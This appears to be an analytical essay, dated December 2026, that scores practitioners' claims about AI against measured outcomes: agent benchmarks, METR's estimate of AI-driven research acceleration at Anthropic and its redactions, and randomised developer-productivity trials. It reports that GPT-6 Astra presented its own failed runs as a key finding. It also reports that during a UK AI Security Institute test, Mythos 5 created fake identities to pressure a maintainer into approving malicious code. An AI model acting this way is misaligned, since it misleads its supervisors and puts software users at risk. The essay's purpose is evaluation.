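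Independent testers who downloaded the model got lower scores. A private version that Shumer offered over the internet did better. Some users suspected it was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude, but Chaudhary denied this. Within a week Shumer had apologised for getting ahead of himself, and Chaudhary said he couldn't reproduce the original scores. Chaudhary later traced part of the problem to a bug in the grading code.

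The capability claim for Reflection 70B was *not borne out*, and outsiders found this within days because they could run the model themselves. The episode is a good reason to seek outside checks on Shumer's claims about his own results. It is much weaker evidence about the models of 2026, which other people built and anyone could try for $20 a month.

### Scoring the essay

| Claim in the essay | Date given or implied | Verdict in December 2026 |
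|---|---|---|
| AI can build a working app from a short description | February 2026 | True on time, for self-contained apps |
| The result needs no corrections | February 2026 | Not borne out as a general claim |
| Anything that "kind of works" will soon work almost perfectly | August 2026 | Not borne out as a general rule |
| The capability for massive disruption "could be here" | End of 2026 | Too vague to score |
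| Other office workers will go through what programmers did | 2027 to 2031 | No verdict yet |

Nobody outside Shumer's company can check his claim that he was no longer needed for the technical work of his job, but there is better evidence about other heavy users. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay about the company's own research, reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because a line count measures quantity, not quality. The engineers who make Claude were still directing it and reviewing its code that spring, so "describe the outcome and leave" can't have been normal practice in February.

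Customers' spending is a more convincing sign that the tools were useful. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported in April that sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, were running at more than $2.5 billion a year. Although they had followed the field closely for years, coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than they expected. But companies sometimes pay for things that don't help them, and developers can misjudge how much a tool speeds them up, which is why METR has run randomised experiments to measure the effect.

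Shumer's boldest checkable claim was that if AI could "kind of" do something in February, the reader could be "almost certain" that it would do it nearly perfectly in six months. That has happened for some tasks. In tests from the autumn of 2026, though, AI could partly do many others but still couldn't finish them to a professional standard.

The essay also mentions that software companies had lost $1 trillion in market value in a week. Share prices reflect investors' forecasts, and some of those investors had presumably been reading practitioners' claims about AI, so the loss isn't evidence that AI had affected the economy.

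### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

The research organisation Epoch AI has tested whether agents are ready for jobs by giving them work that its own staff do. In February 2026 one of its senior researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over his work to AI, which failed every task he set. He expected that to change by the end of the decade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test from October, with tasks in five categories of the staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects.

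Epoch judged the output by the standards it applies to its employees. Each task has a rubric, a list of requirements that good work must meet. A score of 100% means Epoch would be happy to automate the task. The models had to find the relevant context and use tools, as an employee would. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

Despite the 65% score, Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. Some requirements are also much easier than others. The models could suggest promising research directions, for instance, but had more trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

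A score of 65% can be far from acceptable. Suppose a rubric has 20 requirements and a model has a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It will meet all 20 about once in 5,500 attempts. To have an even chance of meeting them all, it would need to meet each one about 97% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, since a model that misunderstands the task will fail several at once, so the true odds are probably better. Even so, average scores can probably rise for a long time while almost no work is good enough to use, and then a few more points can make a lot of it usable.

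Some of the mistakes were hard to spot. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. A supervisor who read only the write-up might have believed it. In another task, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graph despite having many examples of Epoch's house style, whereas one of Epoch's designers drew a simple chart. Overall, the models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples.

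Epoch's average is a poor measure of progress because the test changes as AI improves. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that AI has mastered, the average could stay near 65% for years while the staff hand over more of their work. The number of tasks removed would be more informative.

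A month later Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's own index of general capability, so even the top-ranked models could not do this work unaided. As of November 2026, the claim that agents could take over jobs like these was *not borne out*. Epoch is a single small organisation and its staff wrote the standards, but it has little obvious reason to be unfair to AI, and it does a lot of coding and data analysis, which suit the models well.

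Practitioners' verdicts on Fable 5.2 varied with the kind of work they had in mind. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, called the model "almost" artificial general intelligence, or "jagged AGI", meaning far better at some things than others. Mollick had asked it to hack some hardware, start a profitable business and do original academic research. Mowshowitz recommends the model for long or difficult tasks, but thinks it is not noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes. Epoch's results are compatible with both opinions.

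### Freelance work and the choice of occupations

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work, with freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and web development. Agents get no partial credit, and they pass a project only if human judges decide their work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the index first came out. By July 2026 Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

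Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of the projects, or about one in six, but the best score had risen sixfold in under a year. That growth matters more for Shumer's prediction about other occupations, which runs to 2031. Only the 15.8% mattered to an employer deciding in July whether to replace a freelance architect with an agent, and even that was an average across fields, not a figure for architecture. The newer agents also had better software around the model, so the models don't account for all of the improvement.

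The choice of occupations to test can also change the answer. Agents' Last Exam, which appeared in June 2026, is meant to cover the economy broadly. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a mistake, because it means choosing fields by their share of national output or from a standard list of occupations, while AI's effects will concentrate in a few fields. Their own benchmark, GDPx, therefore leaves out industries such as government and real estate. Its 206 tasks come from fields where a better model is worth a lot of money, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading.

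Leaving out the industries where AI matters least is a reasonable way to find out how good the best models are at valuable work, but it makes the technology look more transformative than it is. It would therefore be a bad way to test Shumer's claim, which covered nearly every job that people do on a screen. Kan and colleagues also observe that Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks, so an agent can be good enough for a job and still not be worth its price. On their tests, GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, the occupation where most of these claims began.

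### AI that helps to build AI

Practitioners' most consequential claim of 2026 is that AI now speeds up the development of AI. Anthropic's essay supports it with test results as well as line counts. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data, AI systems' success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing other people's research is useful but falls well short of doing new research, so a test like this can't measure how much faster a company is developing AI.

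METR tried to measure that directly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that they saw scores for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models themselves.

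The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
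| Other reasonable ways to do the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

At 1.9 times its earlier rate, Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress in one year. The 1.4 figure is the hardest to reconcile with that conclusion. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Only the first explanation would put the true acceleration below 1.9. Anthropic's models also score close to the maximum on more and more of the underlying tests, which makes recent progress harder to measure.

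The estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and otherwise improved at its usual rate, but the recent internal models make that argument hard to maintain. Outsiders who doubted the acceleration lacked some of the most important data, so they weren't necessarily reasoning badly.

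METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors unrelated to AI probably contributed in late 2025, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The pace has risen from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that increase is about 0.7, so AI's help alone would raise it to roughly 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues also arrive at 1.7.

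A doubling of progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, sets out the reasoning:

1. Progress comes from better methods and from more computing power. If the growth of computing power normally supplies between a third and a half of progress and doesn't speed up, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times.
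2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from experiments, which need computing power of their own. In a simple model where the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of the work. Researchers would therefore need to work 4 to 9 times as fast.
3. The easiest discoveries go first, and faster research uses them up sooner. After several months at the higher speed, the figure today is perhaps 10 times.

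Anthropic's staff informally put the speed-up from their internal models at about 12 times, which Cotra considers surprisingly close to the modelled estimate of 10. The agreement is encouraging, but both numbers are uncertain. The 10 comes from a deliberately simple model and changes a lot if AI has sped up progress by 1.3 times rather than 2, and the 12 is the kind of self-report that people often get wrong.

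METR's assessment found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". This doesn't support the idea that AI now builds itself. All of the assessment's figures concern well-specified tasks, and nobody knows how closely performance on these tasks tracks more open-ended abilities.

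### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential before publication. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still list the kinds of evidence it had seen, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

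These redactions weaken some conclusions more than others. Readers can see how the estimate of 1.9 varies with the method, but they have to trust METR on the 80% because, as Cotra points out, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. They also have to trust METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration, because Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

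METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models, and had one team member's work double-checked because that person had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic cancelled one planned check partway through. The check covered how Anthropic divides its computing power between improving its models and making them safe, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not yet reached any conclusion.

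Anthropic's public claim about how much AI sped up its work was slightly more modest than an outside estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as significant but still less than twofold. A confidential version gave a central estimate just under two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own leading indicators.

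Anthropic had a reason to be careful about saying that progress had doubled in speed, because its safety policy treats that rate as a threshold if AI is plausibly responsible. The company wrote in a stock-market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, whereas Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold, though it agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

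Several well-informed outsiders had expected much less. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Lifland and colleagues had published forecasts less than three months earlier, and even the most aggressive gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Mowshowitz had not expected them to be surprised, since people inside the companies had been saying for some time that AI was accelerating their work. Dismissing those statements as hype would have been a mistake in this case.

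The claim that AI substantially speeds up research at Anthropic was therefore probably *true on time*, but the size of the speedup is uncertain and the public can't check much of the evidence.

### Mythos, Fable and cyberattacks

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. It reported that the model had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access first to companies and groups that maintain important software, and warned that the consequences for the economy and national security could be severe if such abilities spread. The testimonials for Mythos 5.2, released in November with Fable 5.2, again praised the model for finding problems that other models miss.

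The warning has no date or measure of severity, so on its own it is *too vague to score*. Counting successful cyberattacks since these models came out would measure their impact rather than their capability. Suppose attackers use AI to attempt 50% more break-ins, while defenders use the same models to repair so many weaknesses that each attempt is a third less likely to succeed. The number of successful attacks stays the same (1.5 × 2/3 = 1), even though AI has changed the work of both sides.

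A flat count could have other causes too. Many attackers get in with a stolen password or a misleading email, so a model that finds obscure software flaws adds little to what they can already do. Some victims take months to discover a break-in, and others never report one. A count also gives the same weight to a hijacked email account and a hospital that has to close. Developers can keep their most capable models away from most criminals, at least for a while, as Anthropic was trying to do in April.

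During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. Anthropic confirmed this, according to Bot Mutiny, and the institute's investigations found no evidence of real-world harm. A count of damaging attacks would leave the episode out, even though it is a clear warning that the model has a dangerous ability.

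If someone predicts a surge of attacks within a year and the count stays flat, that prediction is *not borne out*, whatever the reason. They could still have been right about the model, and the warning itself may have helped if it persuaded companies to repair their software in time.

### Large gains, small totals

Shumer's largest claim was about the economy, where AI's effects are much harder to find than in benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues write that AI's economic impact "seems to be growing more slowly" than the list of tests on which it beats people. They say this is because work at 65% of the required standard still needs a person to find and fix each mistake.

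Those repairs can take up much of the time an agent saves. An employee might need ten hours for a task that an agent can draft in a few minutes. If the employee then spends three hours checking the draft and three and a half correcting it, the agent saves 35% of the time. If such tasks fill a fifth of everyone's working week, and half of all workers use an agent for them, the saving across all work is 3.5%. Spread over four years, that is less than 1% a year, which economists would struggle to separate from ordinary fluctuations in productivity.

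If the agent improves until its drafts need only half an hour of checking, the saving on each task rises from 35% to 95%, and the saving across all work rises from 3.5% to 9.5%, with no new users or kinds of task. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a small effect today is weak evidence about the effect of a somewhat better system.

On Cotra's figures, Anthropic researchers who work about ten times as fast produce only about twice the progress, because the company's supply of computing power hasn't grown any faster. Most other businesses have bottlenecks that AI does even less to remove. A law firm that drafts contracts in a tenth of the time still has to wait for the other side's lawyers, and a builder who gets drawings instantly still has to pour the concrete.

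The companies with the largest gains are also tiny compared with the economy. Anthropic employs thousands of people, while the American workforce is more than 160 million, so even a tenfold speed-up at Anthropic would barely change national figures. Claude Code's revenue of $2.5 billion a year was less than a hundredth of one percent of American output. Some customers surely got more value from it than they paid, but even ten times that revenue would be hard to see in national figures.

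Employment figures respond slowly as well, partly because a company can shrink a department by not replacing people who leave. The fall in employment among American software developers aged 22 to 25 may be an early sign of an effect, but the payroll data on it ended in July 2025, before any of the models of 2026 existed. Total output can instead overstate the effect, because building data centres raises it whether or not they turn out to be useful. Strong growth during a construction boom therefore wouldn't prove that AI had made workers more productive.

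Small totals in December 2026 count against anyone who promised that AI would have transformed the economy by now. Shumer didn't quite promise that. He expected the economic effects to lag behind AI's capabilities, and his deadline for other professions is still more than four years away.

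## Experiments on whether practitioners can judge their own gains

Outsiders can't check Shumer's account of his own job, but they can test whether people who use AI tools correctly judge how much the tools help them. In a 2025 test, METR found that experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

Many claims about usefulness rest on practitioners' beliefs about their own gains. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that its power users put their own speed-up from Claude Opus 4.5 at a median of two times and a mean of over three, as quoted by wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong. The mean is probably higher because a few people reported very large gains. Hjalmar Wijk, whose comments wunan reproduces, suspected that the numbers were inflated.

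### Why self-report isn't enough

Someone who says AI cut a job from three hours to two can time the two hours but can only guess at the three, because they can't do the same job afresh without AI. Comparing jobs done with AI to jobs done without it doesn't solve the problem, because people probably choose to use AI on the jobs that suit it.

In a randomised experiment, participants first list the tasks they plan to do. A coin flip, rather than their own choice, then determines whether they may use AI on each one. With enough tasks, those assigned to AI and those assigned to no AI should be about equally hard, so a difference in average time is probably due to AI. If participants also estimate how much AI helped, the experimenter can compare their estimates with the measured difference.

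### METR's trial of 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this kind with 16 developers and 246 tasks. The developers worked on large public software projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour to do work they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features. On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, they could use any AI tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

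One task was to fix a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it wrongly counted the extra exclamation marks as separate sentences. Before the coin flip, the developer predicted that the fix would take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the task to be done without AI, and the developer fixed the bug in 24 minutes, with no further work after review.

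The repair took 24 minutes without AI, rather than the predicted hour, because the bug was easier than it looked. If the coin had allowed AI and the repair had taken just as long, the developer could easily have mistakenly credited AI with saving 36 minutes.

On average, tasks took 34% longer when developers could use AI. Some of this difference was due to chance, because the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder, judging by the developers' predictions. After adjusting for this, Becker and colleagues estimated that AI increased the time by 19%. The confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39%.

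| Source of the estimate | Effect of allowing AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Measurement | 19% more |

The outside experts knew the study's design, and METR offered to pay them for accuracy, but their predictions were further off than the developers'.

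To illustrate the size of the developers' mistake, suppose a task would take 100 minutes by hand and takes 119 with AI. Someone who believes AI saved 20% must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes by hand. The developers could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well (their predictions correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, where 1 would be a perfect relationship), but they were wrong about how AI affected those times.

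Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output or doing nothing visible. Some said that working with AI took less effort. This may have made the work seem faster, although the trial didn't establish that this was why they misjudged their speed.

The measured times are mostly developers' own reports of how long they spent on each task. But reporting that is much easier than estimating how long the task would have taken under other conditions, and METR could compare many of the reports with the recordings.

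### Objections to the trial

The trial is better evidence that people misjudge their gains than that AI slowed anyone down. It had only sixteen participants, and if the true slowdown was 2%, it would hardly matter. But the developers would still have been wrong to think they had saved 20% of their time.

The developers also knew their code unusually well, having made an average of 1,500 contributions to projects averaging 1.1 million lines. AI could therefore add little to their knowledge and could easily break the projects' unwritten rules. Becker and colleagues acknowledge this. They found a larger slowdown on the tasks that developers knew best, and wrote that people starting small projects from scratch might save a lot of time. Shumer's apps were projects of that kind, so the trial doesn't contradict his account.

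A related test by METR (2025) shows that the time could go into repairing the AI's code. METR staff inspected 15 code changes that an AI agent had written unaided and estimated how long a person would need to make each one acceptable. Changes that had passed all the human-written tests still needed about 26 minutes of repairs, a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers had taken on average to do the whole job. The problem persisted with later agents. According to METR's research notes from March 2026, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed a popular coding benchmark's tests.

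Some critics blamed the slowdown on inexperience, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. But those who had used it slowed down about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. This is reasonable evidence against a quick learning effect, but it can't show what someone would achieve after a thousand hours.

The age of the tools is a more serious limitation. Claude Opus 4.6, released a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon more than ten times as long. Becker and colleagues warned that better models could speed up these same developers, so the 19% figure is not a reliable estimate of AI's effect in 2026. The finding about judgement is probably less dated. A newer model doesn't make it easier to estimate how long the work would have taken by hand, and people who rarely work by hand any more may find it harder.

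### The follow-up, and the people who refused

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and a larger group. METR (2026) reported in February that it had data on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial.

| Group | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
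| Returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| New developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result alone shows that AI saved time. But the returning developers' estimated saving of 18% is close to the 20% that developers wrongly believed they were saving in the first trial. If the estimate is accurate, that belief was *right but early* by less than a year.

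METR considered the data unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from it. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand.

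Withholding such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. AI makes no difference to five of them and halves the time for the other five, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer withholds four of the five that AI speeds up, the experiment includes only six tasks, which take 600 minutes without AI and 550 with it. The measured saving will tend to be about 8%. The same thing happens if the people who gain most from AI don't take part.

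Unfinished work can cause a similar error. Some developers were less likely to complete a task when randomly assigned to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks, work without AI looks faster than it is. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran also no longer knew how many minutes to count toward each task.

METR concluded that its results were probably a lower bound and that developers were likely faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it couldn't tell by how much. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) tried to estimate the bias roughly. TFD estimated a 6% speed-up across the whole sample and 25% for the developer who gained most. The overall estimate rose to 20% when TFD assumed that half the relevant work was missing and that AI helped with it about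 as much as in the most favourable cases on record. TFD deliberately chose assumptions that favour a large gain, but nobody can observe the missing tasks, so the true speed-up could be higher than 20%.

The refusals are themselves evidence, because these developers gave up $50 an hour for work of their own choosing, while someone who tells a surveyor that AI doubles their speed gives up nothing. One developer wrote that doing too much "the old fashioned way" was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had cut the pay from $150, so refusing meant giving up less money, which probably explains some of the increase in refusals.

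Still, a refusal shows how much someone wants the tool, not how much time it saves. Many developers in the first trial kept using Cursor after it had slowed them down. People may refuse because they want to avoid tedious work, or because they have lost the habit of doing it. Refusal is better evidence that AI is valuable to programmers than that it speeds up their work by any particular amount.

### Comparing two models

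Both experiments compared AI with no AI, which is the wrong comparison for judging a new release because most people who get a new model already have an older one. If a new model makes people three times as fast as they would be without AI, and its predecessor made them 2.9 times as fast, a trial against no AI would show a large effect even though the new release made them only about 3% faster.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active work to reduce the running time of the same program, which fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose).

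People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This is a stronger test of a release than a practitioner's account of switching models, because the participants didn't choose their model and the program's running time is an objective score.

The design also avoids many of the problems with the earlier follow-up. Enthusiasts have less reason to refuse to take part because nobody has to work without AI, and participants can't hold back the tasks that suit AI best because there is only one fixed task.

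METR gave up variety by testing only one kind of task, making a program run faster. That task has a measurable result, which suits current agents, and the 1.8 figure might be much lower for a task such as deciding which experiment to run. The figure also describes the time needed to reach a particular result, so it doesn't mean that Fable 5 users ended up with a program 1.8 times as fast. Improvements usually get harder to find, so the second half of the day may have added little. The figure is best treated as an early result, since METR published the pilot as a research note, a format it calls unpolished and reviews less thoroughly than its main research.

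### The developers who lost Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 became available, an American export-control directive cut off access to it for 19 days, which allowed a test of the same model in ordinary work. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 and compared them with 8,908 who had used Claude Opus 4.8 throughout. Developers weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, but those who lost Fable 5 didn't choose when they lost it.

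Hua counted *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that someone with authority over the project can accept, or merge. The share merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 available than during the suspension, with an interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. The developers didn't slow down without Fable 5 either, opening 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after access returned. During the suspension, most used Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on a well-known coding benchmark.

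The merge rate was a poor measure of improvement, so this result is weak evidence against METR's pilot. Before Fable 5 came out, these developers already got 92.7% of their pull requests merged, so even a perfect model could have raised the rate by only about seven points. A merge also mostly meant that the author was satisfied, since in a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, authors had merged 95% themselves and 90% had no approval from anyone else.

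Weekly output has no such ceiling. Hua also studied ordinary model upgrades, where developers chose whether to switch. Those who switched got 2.4% more pull requests merged per week than those who didn't, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. If the new models had made these developers 1.8 times as productive and each pull request had stayed the same size, Hua would almost certainly have detected the increase.

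Pull request counts can miss a gain because pull requests don't stay the same size. A developer with a better model may attempt a harder feature and still submit five changes that day. Developers may also be limited by how quickly they can decide what to build. Both results can be correct if Fable 5 greatly speeds up a well-defined optimisation task and ordinary programming contains a lot of other work. Hua's null result is therefore a good reason not to apply the 1.8 multiplier to a whole job.

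Faster coding also creates extra work, some of which falls on other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. It reports that individual gains persisted in May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than those gains. A developer can therefore truthfully report finishing early, even if a colleague later has to spend time finding the mistakes.

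### Misjudged gains in other experiments

People misjudge AI's help outside programming too. In an experiment published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. They randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with their usual materials, an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or a version that gave hints instead of answers. Compared with students who used the usual materials, those with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without AI.

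The students with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less. Those with the version that gave hints thought they had done better on the exam, but they had done about as well as the students without AI. The experiment used a 2023 model and teenagers, so the percentages don't carry over to professionals in 2026, but the students' mistake is a familiar one. They could see that they were solving more problems and took this as a sign of how well they would do alone, which they couldn't see.

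People can also underestimate what AI does for them. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which developers with an AI assistant built a simple web server 56% faster than a control group. The participants estimated the gain at only about 35%. The task was small and self-contained, with ready-made tests, and the tool worked unusually well on it. Subtracting a fixed amount from self-reports therefore won't correct them.

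### Which impressions to trust

Practitioners are most reliable when they report what an AI can do. Someone who asks for an app can open it and see whether it runs, without having to guess how the work would have gone without the AI. The developers in METR's first trial noticed plenty of failures and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Their judgement went wrong only when they had to estimate from these experiences how much time the AI had saved.

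Practitioners may also have a fair idea of which tasks AI helps with most. In the follow-up data, TFD found a 12% speed-up on tasks where developers had predicted AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. This is weak evidence, because TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and preferred one that gave a large difference. But it suggests that a developer's advice on where to use AI could be worth following even when the developer overestimates how much time it will save.

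The size of a claimed gain deserves much less trust. In the 2025 trial, developers thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI but were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If that factor applied generally, a self-reported doubling would mean a real speed-up of about 1.3 times, and any report below 1.5 times could reflect a slowdown. The web-server experiment shows that the factor isn't constant, but the trial's figure gives a sense of how large a reported speed-up must be to remain a speed-up after correcting for an error of that size.

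Asking about value instead of speed helps a little. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about both, defining value as what they, their team or their managers would find valuable. The 349 respondents reported a median gain in value of 1.4 to 2 times, though METR saw reasons to doubt the gain was that large.

Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose a researcher uses AI to build an interactive chart in one hour that would have taken ten by hand, a tenfold speed-up. The researcher would never have spent ten hours on the chart and might consider it worth two hours of ordinary work, which would make the gain in value twofold. There may be no gain on the emails and meetings that fill the rest of the day, so the researcher could honestly report a tenfold gain, a twofold gain or none.

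Practitioners' impressions of their own speed are weakest as evidence for claims about impact, because they leave out the colleagues who check the work and the tasks the practitioner never does. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. This estimate is more credible than Anthropic employees' impressions because METR based it mainly on the models' measured progress.

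Practitioners who want others to believe their claims that AI is useful could flip a coin before each task to decide whether to use it. With 20 tasks instead of 246, the range of uncertainty in METR's first trial would have been about three and a half times as wide, or roughly a factor of 1.7 in either direction. That is far too imprecise to detect a 20% time saving, but precise enough to test a claim that AI makes someone ten times as fast.

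## Dated forecasts compared with what happened

Dated forecasts are the easiest claims to check, because anyone can look up what happened once the date has passed. Practitioners have made them about AI since the 1950s. The older forecasts were mostly too optimistic, but many recent ones were too pessimistic, at least about what AI would be able to do.

### Famous forecasts by individuals

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped build one of the first AI programs, published four predictions in the journal *Operations Research*. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, critics would accept computer-written music as having real aesthetic value, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

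| Forecast | Date promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A computer is world chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1958) | 1968 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer discovers and proves an important theorem (Simon and Newell, 1958) | 1968 | 1996 at the earliest |
| Most theories in psychology are programs (Simon and Newell, 1958) | 1968 | Not fulfilled |
| A perceptron that can read and write (US Navy, 1958) | About 1959 | A machine that could learn to recognise letters, in 1960 |
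| Deep learning outperforms radiologists (Hinton, 2016) | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Fulfilled for some narrow tasks |
| A million Tesla robotaxis (Musk, 2019) | 2020 | A small service began in 2025 |
| AI vastly smarter than humans (Musk, 2020) | 2025 | Not by December 2026 |

The chess forecast was *right but early* by 29 years. The theorem forecast is harder to date. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, but it did not come up with the conjecture itself.

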